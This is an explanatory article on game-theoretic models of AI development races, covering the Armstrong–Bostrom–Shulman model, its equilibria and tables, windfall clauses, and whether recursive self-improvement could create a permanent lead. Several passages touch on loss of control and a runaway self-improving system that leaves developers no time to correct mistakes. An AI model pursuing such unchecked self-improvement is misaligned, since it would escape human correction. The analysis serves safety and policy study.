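# AI race models without a finish line or a single prize

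## The standard race model and what it predicts

An AI race is a competition in which several developers, usually companies and sometimes states, each try to build more capable AI systems before the others do. Researchers have written formal models of such races since at least 2013, taking much of the mathematics from older work on patent races. Most of the models deal with the worry that a careful developer may fall behind a careless one, because testing a system, studying its risks and holding back a release take time and computing power. If every developer reasons this way, all may end up less careful than any of them would like.

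The best-known models treat AI competition as a race to a finish line, a point in development after which the order of the competitors no longer changes. The winner gets the only prize. Critics respond that AI development has no such finish line and no such prize. This leaves open whether competing AI developers spend too little on safety, and whether that conclusion depends on modeling development as a race to one prize.

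At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. By September, Amodei was calling for "pacing the frontier", which means advancing the most capable systems no faster than safety research and institutions can keep up. In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report that other company heads soon voiced support and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort. They also report that critics warned in response that government intervention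 could mainly protect the incumbent firms.

### Too little safety compared with what?

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators set rules. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that these incentives are weaker for AI companies, partly because customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is. Competition weakens them further by making speed more valuable. They described the result as a collective action problem, in which companies would prefer that everyone take care, but each gains by taking less care itself.

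Underinvestment in safety means less safety effort than the competing developers would choose if they decided jointly. This benchmark counts only the developers' own gains and losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses such a joint optimum and notes that it leaves out benefits to customers and losses to everyone outside the industry. The best level of caution for society may therefore be higher than the developers would agree on, because a catastrophe would also harm outsiders, or lower, because customers gain from getting better products earlier.

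The models use a Nash equilibrium to predict what developers do when they decide separately. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, since neither friend gains by leaving alone. The definition doesn't determine which shop they choose, and it also allows equilibria that are bad for every player.

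The standard race model doesn't include time, but models that follow developers over time need two more terms, discounting and hazard. Discounting means valuing a payoff less the later it arrives. At 0.25 percent a month, the rate Gan assumes, a payment due in a year is worth about 97 percent of the same payment today. A hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up, and a total hazard of H corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

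### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, an eight-page technical report in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out their model. They wrote it for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Roussel and colleagues call it foundational.

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which chance picks from the range between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions at all) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every unit of safety costs a unit of score, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The precautions of the losing teams make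 no difference to the outcome. The payoffs are:

- 1 for the winner, if its AI works;
- 1 − e for every other team, if the winner's AI works;
- 0 for everyone after a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. e is also the race's prize spread, the difference in payoff between winning and losing when there is no disaster, whatever the teams feel about each other.

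The other important quantity is μ. Dropping its precautions can raise a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 10, differences in capability will usually be much larger than 1, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, the team that takes the fewest precautions will nearly always win.

**No information.** In this case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard the problem was. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

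- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. That is the probability that its best rival was ahead of it by less than ε.
- Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ.
- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

While the gain exceeds the cost, every team keeps cutting. They stop where the two are equal, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives

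s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. If μ is larger, all teams choose complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With three teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level s of 1/3, and the risk of disaster is 67 percent. If the teams decided jointly, they would choose s = 1. Joint safety has no downside in the model, because adding the same amount of safety lowers every team's score equally and leaves their order unchanged. Each team's expected payoff is s/3, which is 1/3 under complete safety and 1/9 in equilibrium, so each team loses two thirds of its possible payoff without improving its chance of winning. The size of this loss is partly due to the simplicity of the model. Real precautions require time and money even when every team adopts them, so a real joint optimum would probably stop short of complete safety.

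**Private information.** Now let each team know its own capability, x, but not that of its rivals. The solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in restating the model: each team makes its best choice given what it believes about facts it cannot see. Here a team's safety depends on its capability,

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the largest risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. The strongest team still wins every time, since x − s(x) rises with x. In the example with three teams the formula reduces to s = x/3. The best of three random draws between 0 and 1 averages 3/4, so the winner's safety averages 1/4 and the risk of disaster is 75 percent. For μ below en − e + 1 the general formula is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

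**Public information.** Finally, let every team know every capability. Only the top two matter now. Call the difference between them Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to go below s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth almost s − Δ to it, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety is no higher than

s = Δ/e,

and that is the level the leader chooses, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With three teams the average gap between the best and the second best is 1/4, which again gives a 75 percent risk of disaster. In general the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) for μ up to e.

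Putting other values into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster, in percent:

| Teams (n) | Capability range (μ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 33 | 63 | 53 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33 | 50 | 53 |

The private and public cases are equal in the first three rows only because e = 1 and μ = 1. Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers. The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

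### Six predictions

1. **Rivals choose less safety than they would jointly.** In the no-information case this holds whenever μ is smaller than en. Beyond that point capability matters so much that nobody gains by cutting corners.

2. **A larger prize spread lowers safety.** Halving e in the example with three teams halves the risk of disaster from 67 to 33 percent when nobody has any information. In the other two cases it also falls, though by less.

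3. **More rivals lower safety.** This is always so in the no-information and public cases. The private case has an exception. Only weak teams take risks there, and with more teams in the race the winner is less likely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. At μ = 5 the same change lowers it from 3.0 to 1.3 percent.

4. **Closer rivals lower safety.** With public information and e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 runs a 50 percent risk of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 runs a 90 percent risk.

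5. **More information raises the danger.** In every row of the table the teams are safest when they know nothing. Whether it is worse to know only one's own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity: at low e and low μ, public information can be the safer of the two.

6. **One developer's restraint achieves little.** Armstrong and colleagues did not prove this, but their model implies something close to it. Suppose that one of the three teams in the example adopts complete safety while the other two stay at 1/3. It now wins only if its capability exceeds that of both rivals by more than 2/3, which happens once in 81 races. The risk of disaster drops from 67 to 66 percent, and the careful team's expected payoff drops from 1/9 to 1/81.

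The sixth prediction needs a qualification because the rivals may notice that one team is being careful. If they then treat that team as out of the race, only two teams are racing, and the risk under the two-team formula is 50 percent. This is an improvement, but the three teams could reduce the risk to zero together. In a working paper that uses a different model and illustrative numbers, Gan also finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs.

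Based on their results, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between groups, encouraging teams to merge, and steering research toward approaches in which carelessness brings little advantage. Where enmity or capability is high, they also saw a case for teams to keep their knowledge secret. Competition authorities do not usually welcome mergers between leading firms, and people who propose AI oversight tend to want more disclosure. Because some of this advice conflicts with common policy views, it is important to know whether the predictions hold outside this one model.

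*Racing to the precipice* acknowledges that its model is simple. A footnote in the 2013 report lists possible refinements: fuzzy information about capability, different levels of enmity between different teams, uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes, and a dynamic process "rather than rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium". The abstract of the journal version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) adds a condition for the model's practical use: "Should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

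### Two repairs that keep the race

Some later authors kept the single contest and changed its details, and even that was enough to shift some predictions.

In the original model the team with the top score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this too strong, since research always involves luck. They studied two states and replaced the certain win with a logit contest, a rule under which the chance of winning rises smoothly with a competitor's lead. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

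exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m is the contest sensitivity, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 73 percent of the time at m = 2 and 99 percent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches the certainty assumed in the 2013 model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, which fits the general idea that risk grows with how much a small lead can win. Their result on information departs further from the original. States that learn they are far apart relax, while states that learn they are close together cut safety sharply. Unless the race is highly decisive, the relaxing effect is stronger, so public information is safer than private information. They illustrate this effect with Albert Einstein, who said after the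 Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Their result casts some doubt on the general form of the fifth prediction, even in a model with a finish line and a single winner.

Roussel and colleagues changed the payoffs instead. In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, because both are worth 0 at e = 1. That is a strange assumption if the disaster could be human extinction. In their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, two states choose between racing and pausing, and the harm from losing control of the technology can exceed the whole value of a safe win. This adds two possible outcomes to mutual racing and mutual caution. In one, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. In the other, the leader pauses while the laggard keeps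 racing.

The equilibrium derived above depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a disaster is worth −D to every team instead of 0. The gain from a small cut in safety stays at εse/μ, because the difference in safety between the cutting team and the rival it displaces is negligible. The expected loss rises to ε(1 + D)/n, because a disaster is now worse. The equilibrium becomes s = μ(1 + D)/(en). In the example with three teams, a D of 2 is enough to bring every team to complete safety. Self-interest can therefore produce caution even in a one-shot race for one prize, provided the developers fear a catastrophe much more than defeat and believe that their own choices affect how likely a catastrophe is.

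### Four disputed assumptions

Neither repair touches the general shape of the contest. Four assumptions give it that shape, and each of them is open to dispute.

**A single ending.** In the standard model, the teams compare scores once, and nothing happens afterwards. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that much of the discussion assumed a definitive endpoint, although the case for one remained speculative. They described an alternative, a perpetual research race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other with no endpoint. They thought companies in such a race would still have reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small, and that only a leader with a comfortable lead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

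The standard race model has a single prize. One team receives 1 and every other team receives 1 − e, whether it came a close second or a distant last. A logit contest gives trailing teams some chance of winning, but the version used by Emery-Xu and colleagues still has only one winner. Markets often divide rewards differently. Askell and colleagues cited research suggesting that late entrants can do better than pioneers because they learn from the front-runner's work and know more about customers and regulation. They acknowledged that a first-mover advantage in AI might be weak or absent, and presented their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases.

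In the 2013 model, all payoffs arrive at the end, so teams have nothing to gain or lose before then. *To regulate or not* (2019) drops this assumption. In its model, teams play a number of development rounds and divide a fixed market benefit in each round in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions and works twice as fast as its one careful rival takes two thirds of the market in that round, but with some probability it is found out and earns nothing. Income during the race can therefore encourage speed, by rewarding it immediately, and caution, by giving a company something to lose long before any final outcome.

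Each team chooses its safety level once, before the race, and never revises it. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes this model and the more recent one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which adds market structure, as static games with "once-and-for-all decisions". Their *Racing to Ruin* adds that the problems of observing a rival and coordinating with it over time cannot arise in a static race.

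Armstrong and colleagues justified their equilibrium with a story in which each team reduces its safety a little, sees the others do the same, and reduces it a little more. But teams that can observe each other this way can also see when a rival holds back. Early readers of the report wondered what would happen over several rounds, when each choice would reveal something about a team's view of the capabilities and the risks. Developers might also grow more careful as the danger gets closer, which is impossible in a model where they choose their safety level at the start. In January 2026, Hassabis said he would probably favour a pause if all the others paused. No team in the 2013 model can follow that strategy, because it never sees what its rivals do and moves only once.

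## Whether AI development has a finish line

In July 2025, the Trump administration published a plan for AI policy under the title "Winning the Race". The plan likens the contest with China to the space race, which ended, at least in popular memory, when American astronauts landed on the Moon. Whether AI development could end in a similar way depends on what people mean by a finish line. They can mean any of four events:

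1. **A technical milestone.** Someone builds a system that can do a certain thing for the first time.
2. **A permanent order.** From this point on, nobody can overtake anybody else.
3. **The end of the danger.** From this point on, no developer's haste can cause a catastrophe.
4. **Final payoffs.** Everyone has received whatever the contest will bring them.

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, all four happen at the same moment. One team builds the first AI, no other team can overtake it, chance decides once whether there is a disaster, and every team collects its payoff. Real technologies can reach one of these points and never reach the others. The atomic bomb and the automobile are two examples:

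| Event | Atomic bomb | Automobile |
|---|---|---|
| Technical milestone | United States, 1945 | Karl Benz, 1886 |
| Permanent order | No: the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 | No: Toyota and Tesla came much later and caught up |
| End of the danger | No: more countries acquired the bomb | No: cars still kill people |
| Final payoffs | In part: the war ended, the rivalry did not | No: carmakers still gain and lose customers |

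The race for the atomic bomb comes closest to having a winner. The American monopoly lasted only four years, but the Second World War ended during those years. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post written before GPT-5, credits that brief dominance with winning the war. Historians disagree about how much the bomb contributed to Japan's surrender, and Germany had already surrendered. Still, the example shows that a temporary lead can win a lasting prize if something important is at stake at the time. It also shows that a milestone can increase the danger, since only one country could have started a nuclear war until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

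Alexander explains that this lead was unusually valuable because the atomic bomb is a binary technology, which a country either has or lacks. There is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. A country without stealth bombers, by contrast, still has planes that are somewhat easier to detect. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, since a developer two years behind can still use its weaker model.

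### The case against a finish line

Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who led policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026) that the United States and China are in several contests at once rather than a single race. They compete over the best models, over chips and data centers, over whose technology other countries adopt, and over putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one contest doesn't automatically bring a lead in another. By Kahl's figures, American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 percent. But China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 35,000, he says in a podcast interview, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). He expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, with each country ahead in different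 areas.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including a race to the bottom. This is a good argument against a single overall winner, but a weaker one against a finish line in one decisive area, because a country with vastly better AI might use it to design better robots and factories too. Kahl's view of the frontier is therefore more relevant here. In the interview, he called it a moving target and estimated that the American lead over China was months, down from one or two years not long before. He also agreed with Chivvis's suggestion that there would be no moment when the clock runs out and one side has won.

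In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the most direct attack on the idea of a permanent order. They argue that military technology accumulates without an endpoint, and that new weapons have always spread to other countries with the means to build them. A leader could make its position permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or threatening it with annihilation. On this view, no technical milestone can be a finish line in the second sense, because the leader would have to create the finish line by force, and a government that intends to do so should say so openly.

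Arbel and Tokson also argue that the leader's progress helps its rivals, because knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of its models that reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Companies can also train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has reported campaigns by three Chinese developers that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

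Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some knowledge does not spread easily. The leaders in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the most advanced chips, have kept their leads for decades. They attribute this to industrial capacity, capital and manufacturing skill that nobody can learn from a paper. Alexander also uses the stealth bomber as an example, in his case of a technology without a decisive winner. The two uses are compatible because even a lead that lasts for decades need not settle the payoffs. The United States has long been ahead in stealth, and its rivals are still competing.

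Arbel and Tokson see few network effects in commercial AI markets that would let an early leader keep its customers. A network effect makes a product, such as a telephone system, more valuable to each user as more people use it. They concede that there are strong arguments on both sides and that companies might still find durable advantages in cost, speed or autonomy. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes the same point by distinguishing a simple race, which one competitor wins by being first to reach a benchmark, from a platform race, which can have several winners. AI developers pass benchmarks all the time, but these are finish lines only in a simple race.

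### How a small lead could become permanent

Alexander makes one exception to his argument. If AI systems can improve themselves in a feedback loop, there may be a threshold beyond which capability rises extremely fast. A country six months behind its rival could then find, he writes, that the rival had gained fusion power and starships overnight. In that case, AI would be a binary technology, and whoever crossed the threshold first would have won.

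The argument for a finish line starts with AI systems taking over a growing share of AI research. The developer with the best systems can then do this research fastest, so its lead grows, which speeds up its research further. Eventually its rivals are too far behind to catch up before it does something irreversible. A foreign-policy essay that Kritik Bakis republished as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes this possibility as the extreme case of a world in which catching up is hard and even a narrow lead could be decisive. The essay gives equal space to worlds in which progress levels off or rivals copy every breakthrough, and it does not take the extreme case as its baseline.

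Arbel and Tokson reply that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that hardware and electricity will limit progress. They think a self-improving AI gives a durable advantage only if its growth is exponential. Otherwise, they expect rivals to catch up soon after entering the same cycle of self-improvement. Economists have recently worked on the exact condition for a durable advantage.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a working paper, start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given capability. They ask how strongly today's level of efficiency affects the pace of further improvement. In their baseline model the answer has three parts, each of them an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another:

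- a, the effect of existing efficiency on the pace of new improvements, without any help from AI;
- b, the effect of more capable AI on the pace of new improvements;
- c, the effect of better algorithms on AI capability.

The total strength of the feedback is

φ = a + bc.

If φ is below 1, growth slows down unless developers keep adding researchers and computing power. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating AI research does not guarantee this acceleration, because φ can stay below 1 if the difficulty of finding good ideas rises quickly enough.

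This condition describes a single stream of progress. To see what it means for a lead, suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, but one started six months earlier. Neither copies the other, and the leader's algorithmic efficiency initially grows at a rate of 100 percent a year. The table gives illustrative values for the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's.

| Feedback (φ) | At the start | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 21 months |
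|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

The follower is six months behind in every cell of the table. With weak feedback, that delay matters less over time. With exponential growth, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, so exponential growth is not enough for a runaway lead. The same delay produces a growing gap in capability only when φ is above 1. In the last row, the leader's efficiency would become infinite after 24 months, which is impossible, so some bottleneck would end the acceleration before then.

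Now let the follower copy. If the leader is ahead by a small percentage x, the feedback makes its growth rate higher than the follower's. If g is the leader's current growth rate, this widens the gap by (φ − 1)gx a year. Imitation closes a share δ of the gap, or δx a year. The lead grows only if

(φ − 1)g > δ.

A runaway lead between otherwise equal developers therefore requires a self-sustaining acceleration that widens the gap faster than imitation closes it. If φ were 1.5 and copying alone halved a small gap every six months, the leader's algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 16-fold a year before its lead began to widen. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold for the whole process. An acceleration that continued for long enough would pass the required speed, because g would keep rising.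 A leader could also lower δ by keeping its best models secret.

Cunningham and colleagues list several reasons why an acceleration might stop early. AI might help with only some of the work, for example if it lacks the judgment to choose good research questions. Experiments also require computing power, and they cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Progress could also come in spurts. If training consists of two necessary processes and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost, and further improvement to the first barely lowers the total.

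They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most economically valuable work. A developer in that position could have a permanent lead in AI research but little advantage elsewhere, so most of the payoffs would still be open to its rivals.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that to give a decisive military advantage, an AI would have to surpass both existing weapons and the other advanced AI systems being developed at the same time. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even a very advanced system could neutralize an opponent's nuclear weapons, since many of China's are not connected to networks that an attacker could break into. A country could therefore fall too far behind in AI to catch up and still deter the winner.

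Where a finish line of this kind does exist, crossing it is very dangerous. Alexander notes that a system which jumps from slightly above human level to far beyond it overnight leaves its developer no time to find and correct mistakes. He accuses some advocates of racing of treating AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises safety, and as a decisive weapon when someone proposes a delay. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence, above all that it would bring a decisive military advantage, also imply a higher risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. The second and third meanings of a finish line are therefore in tension, because the faster AI would have to improve to lock in the order of the competitors, the less time anyone would have to make it safe.

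### How long leads have lasted

The best public record of who is ahead comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a comparison Epoch published in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the longest lead, about a year from its release in March 2023. The second-longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

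These figures overstate the turnover among companies because they include developers replacing their own models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and its successor, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3 in April. Globaia, a site that tracks the index over a longer period, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4. Many of the differences are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's ranges for the two models are about 158 to 169 and 158 to 170, so the data don't show which was better.

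The order has so far been stable between countries but not between companies. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This stable order does not amount to a finish line, because nothing in these data suggests that the American lead has become impossible to close. Epoch AI also reports that in 2026, models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

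The speed of progress is a more direct sign of whether a runaway has begun. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose in a straight line, by 14 points a year, after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. A self-sustaining acceleration would probably bend the line upward. But the scale is constructed, so a steady rise on it could correspond to accelerating progress by another measure. The index also covers only models that Epoch can test, so it would miss a lead that a company was building internally.

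Evidence from inside the companies is less reassuring. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and a larger share of the work does not necessarily mean proportionally faster progress. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of an Anthropic safety document, that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, later put the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as 3 times. The estimate refers to an internal model newer than the one Anthropic had just released. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that the released model had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

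AI research can speed up by a factor of 1.9 while φ stays below 1, because a one-time doubling of research speed does not have to cause further speed-ups. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that an acceleration would sustain itself if every additional point on Epoch's index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the increase per point has been about 9 percent since the introduction of coding agents, programs that write and test software on their own. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and note that the figure has been rising.

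At 14 points a year, a gain of 9 percent per point would multiply research productivity by 3.3 every year, and a gain of 15 percent would multiply it by 7.1. METR's figure for the whole effect of AI is 1.9, which is smaller than both. The two estimates measure different things, but the comparison suggests that engineers' gains may not fully carry over into research progress. If so, the feedback is further from the threshold than 9 percent implies. On current evidence, nobody has reached a finish line, meaning a permanent order. The feedback that could create one exists and has been getting stronger, and past leads are little guide to what would happen if it passed the threshold.

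### Racing toward a line that may not exist

Developers have to decide how careful to be before anyone knows whether there is a finish line, so their decisions depend on what they believe. The 2013 model can show how. Suppose that all teams think there is a finish line with probability q. If there isn't one, coming second turns out to be as good as coming first, as long as no disaster happens. A losing team then expects 1 − qe when the winner's AI works, where e is again the enmity between the teams. In the case where nobody knows anything about capabilities, the equilibrium level of safety becomes

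s = μ/(qen).

In the earlier example with three teams, if the teams are certain there is a finish line, the risk of disaster is 67 percent, as before. If they put the probability at one in two, they choose a safety level of 2/3 and the risk falls to 33 percent. If they put it at one in three, they choose complete safety. The formula includes the teams' belief in a finish line but not whether one exists, so teams that are wrongly certain of one take the same risks as they would if it existed, even though there is no prize to win.

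Arbel and Tokson describe a similar process among governments and call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, which gives both fresh evidence that they are racing. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people want. Kahl, who is more resigned, told Chivvis that even people who consider the race a self-fulfilling disaster would find it very hard to stop, because competition between states and between companies keeps it going.

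Some developers have said they believe in something close to a finish line. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later development cycles. The top scores on Epoch's index in June 2026 don't yet show such a gap, at least between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued more cautiously in a January 2025 essay on export controls that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage, because AI systems can eventually help build better ones.

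Other people in the industry have expected the opposite. Arbel and Tokson cite an internal memo by a senior Google engineer titled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", where "moat" means a lasting protection against competitors. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg used a similar argument to defend releasing his company's models for free. He expected AI development to remain so competitive that giving away any one model would not give away a large advantage.

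However, a developer that believes in a finish line does not have to race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. In the 2013 model, this is a promise to act as though e were zero toward such a rival. A developer that kept this promise could be certain that the finish line was near and still have no reason to cut its precautions.

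## Winner-take-all and divided prizes

A contest with a finish line can still leave something for the losers. A company that comes second in a market, for example, usually keeps some customers. If losing is nearly as good as winning, developers have less reason to cut corners. The formal models support this, but dividing a prize helps only if it reduces what a developer gains by being faster than its rivals, and a divided prize can reward speed as strongly as an undivided one.

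### Paying the losers

The 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues already allows for a divided prize, because its enmity parameter e is also the prize spread, the gap between the winner's prize and each loser's. At e = 0.5 each loser gets half as much as the winner, as when three companies split a market 50, 25 and 25 percent. The table gives the probability of disaster, in percent, for three teams with a capability range (μ) of 1.

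| Prize spread (e) | Equivalent market split | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 67 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 33 | 63 | 53 |
| 1/3 | 43 / 29 / 29 | 0 | 55 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 36 / 32 / 32 | 0 | 38 | 14 |

When no team has any information, the danger disappears once the spread e falls to 1/3. At that spread, a small cut in safety improves a team's odds of winning just enough to offset the extra danger. At any smaller spread, cutting safety leaves the team worse off.

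Underinvestment can vanish like this because the only downside of safety in this model is that a team loses ground to its rivals. Safety takes no extra time. When relative position matters little, teams have almost no reason to limit safety, so they choose as much of it as they can. A real developer that spends another year on testing gives up a year of benefits, whatever its rivals do.

The private-information column shows that a small prize spread is not always enough even in this model, since the risk falls only to 25 percent as e approaches zero. A weak team that knows only its own capability may, if it takes more precautions, lose to an even weaker team that takes fewer. When the spread is small, it cares little about losing but worries about a careless winner, so it cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead. The teams could remove this risk by agreeing on complete safety, but they fail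 to do so even though winning is worth barely more than losing.

### Pledging the prize in advance

Developers could also narrow the spread on purpose. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. The proposal was mainly about fairness, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the clause to the 2013 model and finds that it can also make the race safer.

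Let τ be the share of the prize that every firm pledges, and let u be what a donated dollar is worth to a firm compared with a dollar of its own profit. If there is no disaster, the payoffs are:

- (1 − τ) + τu for the winner;
- (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τu for each loser.

Everyone values the donation equally, whoever makes it, so firms compete only for the part that the winner keeps. They behave as if the prize spread were

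e(1 − τ)/(1 − τ + τu).

Suppose three firms start from e = 1, pledge half the prize and value a donated dollar at 60 cents. The effective spread is then 0.625. With no information and μ = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 67 to 47 percent.

The size of the pledge needed to guarantee complete safety depends on when the firms sign. If they sign before anyone knows who is ahead, they have to pledge everything, because the two best firms might turn out to be almost equal, and even a small spread between the prizes would then tempt them to cut safety. Once they know who is leading, they can pledge less. For example, with u = 0.6 again, if the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, a pledge of 62.5 percent is enough to make it choose complete safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because it gives up part of the prize but no longer risks losing all of it to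 a disaster.

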